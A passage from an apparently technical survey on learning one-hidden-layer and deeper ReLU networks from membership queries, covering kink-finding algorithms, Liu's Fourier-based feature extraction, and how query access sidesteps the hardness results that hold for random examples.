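f(x) = 2 ReLU(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 − 2) − ReLU(0.8x_1 − 0.6x_2 + 1.4)

and the line of points (t, 1).

| Part of the line | Output | Gradient of f |
|---|---|---|
| t < −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| −1 < t < 2 | −0.8t − 0.8 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| t > 2 | 0.4t − 3.2 | (0.4, 2.2) |

To find the gradient in the middle part, the learner queries (0, 1), (0.1, 1) and (0, 1.1) and receives −0.8, −0.88 and −0.74. Subtracting the first value from each of the other two and dividing by the step of 0.1 gives the gradient, (−0.8, 0.6).

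At t = 2, the gradient changes by (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The slope along the line increases, so the output weight is 2 rather than −2. The neuron's argument is zero at (2, 1), so its bias is −2. At t = −1, the gradient changes by (−0.8, 0.6) and the slope decreases, so the output weight is −1. The hidden weight vector is (0.8, −0.6) or its opposite, because a neuron that switches on and its mirror image that switches off produce the same kink. Choosing the wrong one changes f only by a linear function, which the learner can correct using the gradient at any point.

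Mixed signs don't hinder the learner in this example because it examines one neuron at a time, whereas a moment adds up all of them. In the eight-neuron network from the CSQ lower bound, the gradient always lies in the hidden plane, and the gradients at two random points determine that plane with probability 3/4. For d = 10 million, computing these two gradients takes about 20 million label queries, while a CSQ algorithm needs more than 10¹⁷ queries of tolerance 0.00014.

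### Kinks that nearly coincide or cancel

The learner still has to find the kinks. A natural method is binary search, which compares the gradient at the middle of an interval with the gradients at its ends and continues in a half where they differ. Chen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which this fails:

F(t) = ReLU(t − c) + ReLU(t − c − s) − ReLU(2t − 2c − s).

This function is a bump that rises to s/2 between c and c + s and is zero everywhere else. Unless the search queries a point inside the bump, every gradient it measures is zero, so it cannot determine which half to search.

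To be sure of hitting the bump, the learner has to query points at most s apart. Near the origin, the bump's root-mean-square size is about 0.18·s^(3/2), so a learner with a target error of 0.01 can ignore bumps narrower than about 0.14. For a target error ε, the spacing must be of order ε^(2/3), so the number of queries grows like a power of 1/ε, whereas binary search would need only about log(1/ε). If we instead scale the bump to a root-mean-square size of 1, the number of queries grows without limit as s shrinks, so any bound on it must depend on the size of the weights and not just on the size of f.

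*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) avoids such cases by assuming that the neurons are in general position. Under this assumption, its algorithm learns networks with one hidden layer, and many with two, in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues do not make this assumption. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Draw a random line and cut a long segment of it into short intervals of equal length.
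2. At the midpoint of each interval, measure the gradient of f and the constant term of the linear function that f equals there.
3. For every pair of intervals, take the difference of the two gradients and of the two constant terms as the weight vector and bias of a candidate neuron.
4. Query f at random Gaussian inputs, and fit a combination of all the candidates and a linear function by least squares.

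The reason the candidates suffice involves the hyperplane on which a neuron's argument is zero. Two kinks on a line can be close together because their neurons have nearly the same hyperplane, or because the line passes near the intersection of two different hyperplanes, which is unlikely for a random line. Chen and colleagues prove that if two hyperplanes differ by more than Δ, in a suitable measure of angle and offset, their kinks are at least about Δ/(k⁴√d) apart, for a fixed failure probability. If the intervals are shorter than this, the learner fails to separate only groups of neurons with nearly the same hyperplane.

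The algorithm doesn't have to separate kinks that are very close together. Let g be the gradient just after such a group of kinks minus the gradient just before it. If g is not too small, the whole group is close to a combination of two neurons that share a hyperplane, one with weight vector g and one with −g. If g is tiny, the kinks nearly cancel and the group is close to a linear function plus a constant. For example, the slope of a very narrow bump changes by 1, −2 and 1, which add up to zero, and the zero function approximates the bump well.

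The algorithm tries all pairs of intervals because it does not identify which ones lie next to a group. An interval that contains a kink can give a meaningless gradient, but the least-squares fit can set the coefficients of the resulting candidates to zero. The predictor may have far more than k neurons, so the learner is not proper.

The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, 1/ε, log(1/δ), R and B. Here ε bounds the squared error, δ is the failure probability, R bounds every |a_i|, and B bounds every |a_ib_i|. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first guarantee for general one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with biases in any learning model. As with the algorithms for positive weights, the proven bound is far from practical. For an L2 error of 0.01, k = 10 and d = 100, the proof uses intervals of length about 10⁻¹⁴ even if we set every unspecified factor to 1. The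 least-squares fit would then have more than 10²⁸ candidates. Trained networks can be much easier to learn, and Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which related heuristics worked on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) uses a query learner for these networks as part of an algorithm that learns a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The algorithm runs the query learner on inputs of length one, which isolate the ReLU part. To learn the attention part, it combines pairs of queries so that the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t removes the ReLUs.

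### Neurons without kinks

Searching for kinks works only for activation functions that have them, and the method of Chen and colleagues assumes exact answers. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, removes both restrictions. The model is

f(x) = σ_1(w_1·x) + … + σ_k(w_k·x),

where the w_i are unit vectors and each σ_i is an unknown function of one variable. The functions may all be different, and k may exceed d. Liu's motivation comes from interpretability research, in which the w_i represent features of a trained model. Researchers call it superposition when there are more features than dimensions.

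Liu assumes that every σ_i is zero at 0 and has slope at most L, and that the sine of the angle between any two directions is at least α. The answers may be wrong by up to η, even adversarially, if η is below some inverse polynomial in d, k, L, 1/α, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and a radius r. The algorithm then uses polynomially many queries and polynomial time to return a sum of the same form that is within ε of f everywhere in the ball of radius r. Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so a ball of radius slightly larger than √d contains almost all of them.

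The algorithm also finds each direction w_i, up to sign and an error of ε, if σ_i differs from every linear function by at least ε somewhere between −r and r. It cannot identify directions whose σ_i is linear, because different sets of vectors can have the same sum.

The method uses the Fourier transform, which expresses f as a combination of waves cos(y·x) and sin(y·x). A function of w·x contains only waves whose frequency vector y is a multiple of w, so the frequencies of f lie on k lines through the origin, which the learner must find.

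Suppose f(x) = cos(3w·x), and let p be the first coordinate of w. The learner queries pairs of inputs that differ by s in the first coordinate and agree in all the others. The average product of the two outputs over widely spread pairs is close to ½cos(3ps). By varying s, the learner finds 3p, the first coordinate of the frequency vector 3w, up to sign. It then repeats this for the other coordinates and also uses pairs that differ in several coordinates at once, which gives the whole vector 3w up to sign.

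With k directions, Liu first rotates the coordinate system at random and tries all pairs of values on a grid for the first two coordinates of y. After the rotation, the k lines are still well separated when projected onto these two coordinates. Away from the origin, each pair is therefore compatible with at most one line, and that line essentially determines the remaining coordinates. The algorithm finds these coordinates one at a time and drops values at which f has almost no waves, so the number of candidates stays polynomial. Once it has the directions, it estimates the waves along each line and adds them up to obtain σ_i. For functions that grow without bound, such as the ReLU, the algorithm must also learn the derivatives of a slightly smoothed f and integrate them.

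For ReLU networks, neither result implies the other. Chen and colleagues allow neurons to be arbitrarily close but require exact answers to queries, while Liu allows small errors in the answers but requires the neurons' directions to be separated. Liu notes that this separation may not be necessary if the goal is only to approximate f.

### What random inputs make hard

These algorithms do not contradict the hardness results for random examples. The CSQ lower bound applies to algorithms that use only averages over Gaussian inputs, and the output at a chosen point is not such an average. In the cryptographic proof, Li and colleagues turn each given CLWE example into one labelled input. To label an input x chosen by the learner, the reduction would have to compute γ w·x, which requires knowing the secret direction w.

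Liu's theorem covers the hard networks of Li and colleagues, since each one is a single function of w·x with slope at most γ = 2√d. (The function may be nonzero at 0, but the learner can subtract that value.) A learner that makes queries can therefore find w in polynomial time, even if the answers contain small errors. Under the lattice assumption, random examples with noise of the same size are not enough for any polynomial-time learner, so the hardness depends on the learner not choosing its inputs.

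The learner also needs outputs at inputs that are close together or differ in a controlled way. For d = 10,000, two random inputs are typically about 141 apart, and their values of w·x differ by about 1.4, or 280 periods of the wave at γ = 200. With queries, the learner can place d + 1 points within a single linear piece and compute a multiple of w from the outputs.

A single neuron with a very negative bias shows the same effect on a smaller scale. With random examples, a learner facing a bias of −3 needs about 740 examples per equation, or 740,000 in total for d = 1,000. With queries, it needs about 740 random inputs to find one at which the neuron is active, and then roughly another 1,000 queries close to that input. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* extends this reduction to arbitrary labels, with an error of at most a constant multiple of opt plus ε. It also shows that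 if the learner can only choose which inputs to label from a pool of random ones, it again needs about as many labels as with random examples, unless the pool is superpolynomially large.

Queries also help when the learner must come within ε of the best possible squared error on arbitrary labels. For a single ReLU, *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that runs in time poly(d)·2^poly(1/ε), while the best known running time with random examples is d^poly(1/ε). The algorithm queries points around a given input to estimate the gradient of a smoothed version of the labels. It then learns within the low-dimensional subspace spanned by the main directions of these gradients.

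### Deeper networks

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues use pseudorandom functions to prove that some networks with a constant number of hidden layers remain hard to learn even with queries. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its values look random to any efficient algorithm without the key, even at inputs the algorithm chooses. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography, six hidden layers are enough for hardness. The proof uses the penalty construction of Daniely and Vardi described earlier. To answer a label query at a point z, the reduction needs the value of the pseudorandom function only at the pattern of signs of z, which it can obtain by a query of its own. The CLWE reduction has no such way to answer queries.

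For depths between one and six hidden layers, the known algorithms need extra assumptions, such as the general-position assumption that Daniely and Granot make for two hidden layers. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows any fixed depth, but replaces the ReLU with an even power such as t⁴ and requires nonnegative weights in every layer after the first. The output is then a convex function of the input, so the algorithm can sample efficiently from the region where the output is below a chosen threshold. It recovers the weights layer by layer from the second moments of these samples and of the gradients in that region. It also needs well-conditioned weight matrices and layers that become narrower. With L layers of weights, the number of queries grows roughly like d^(L²).
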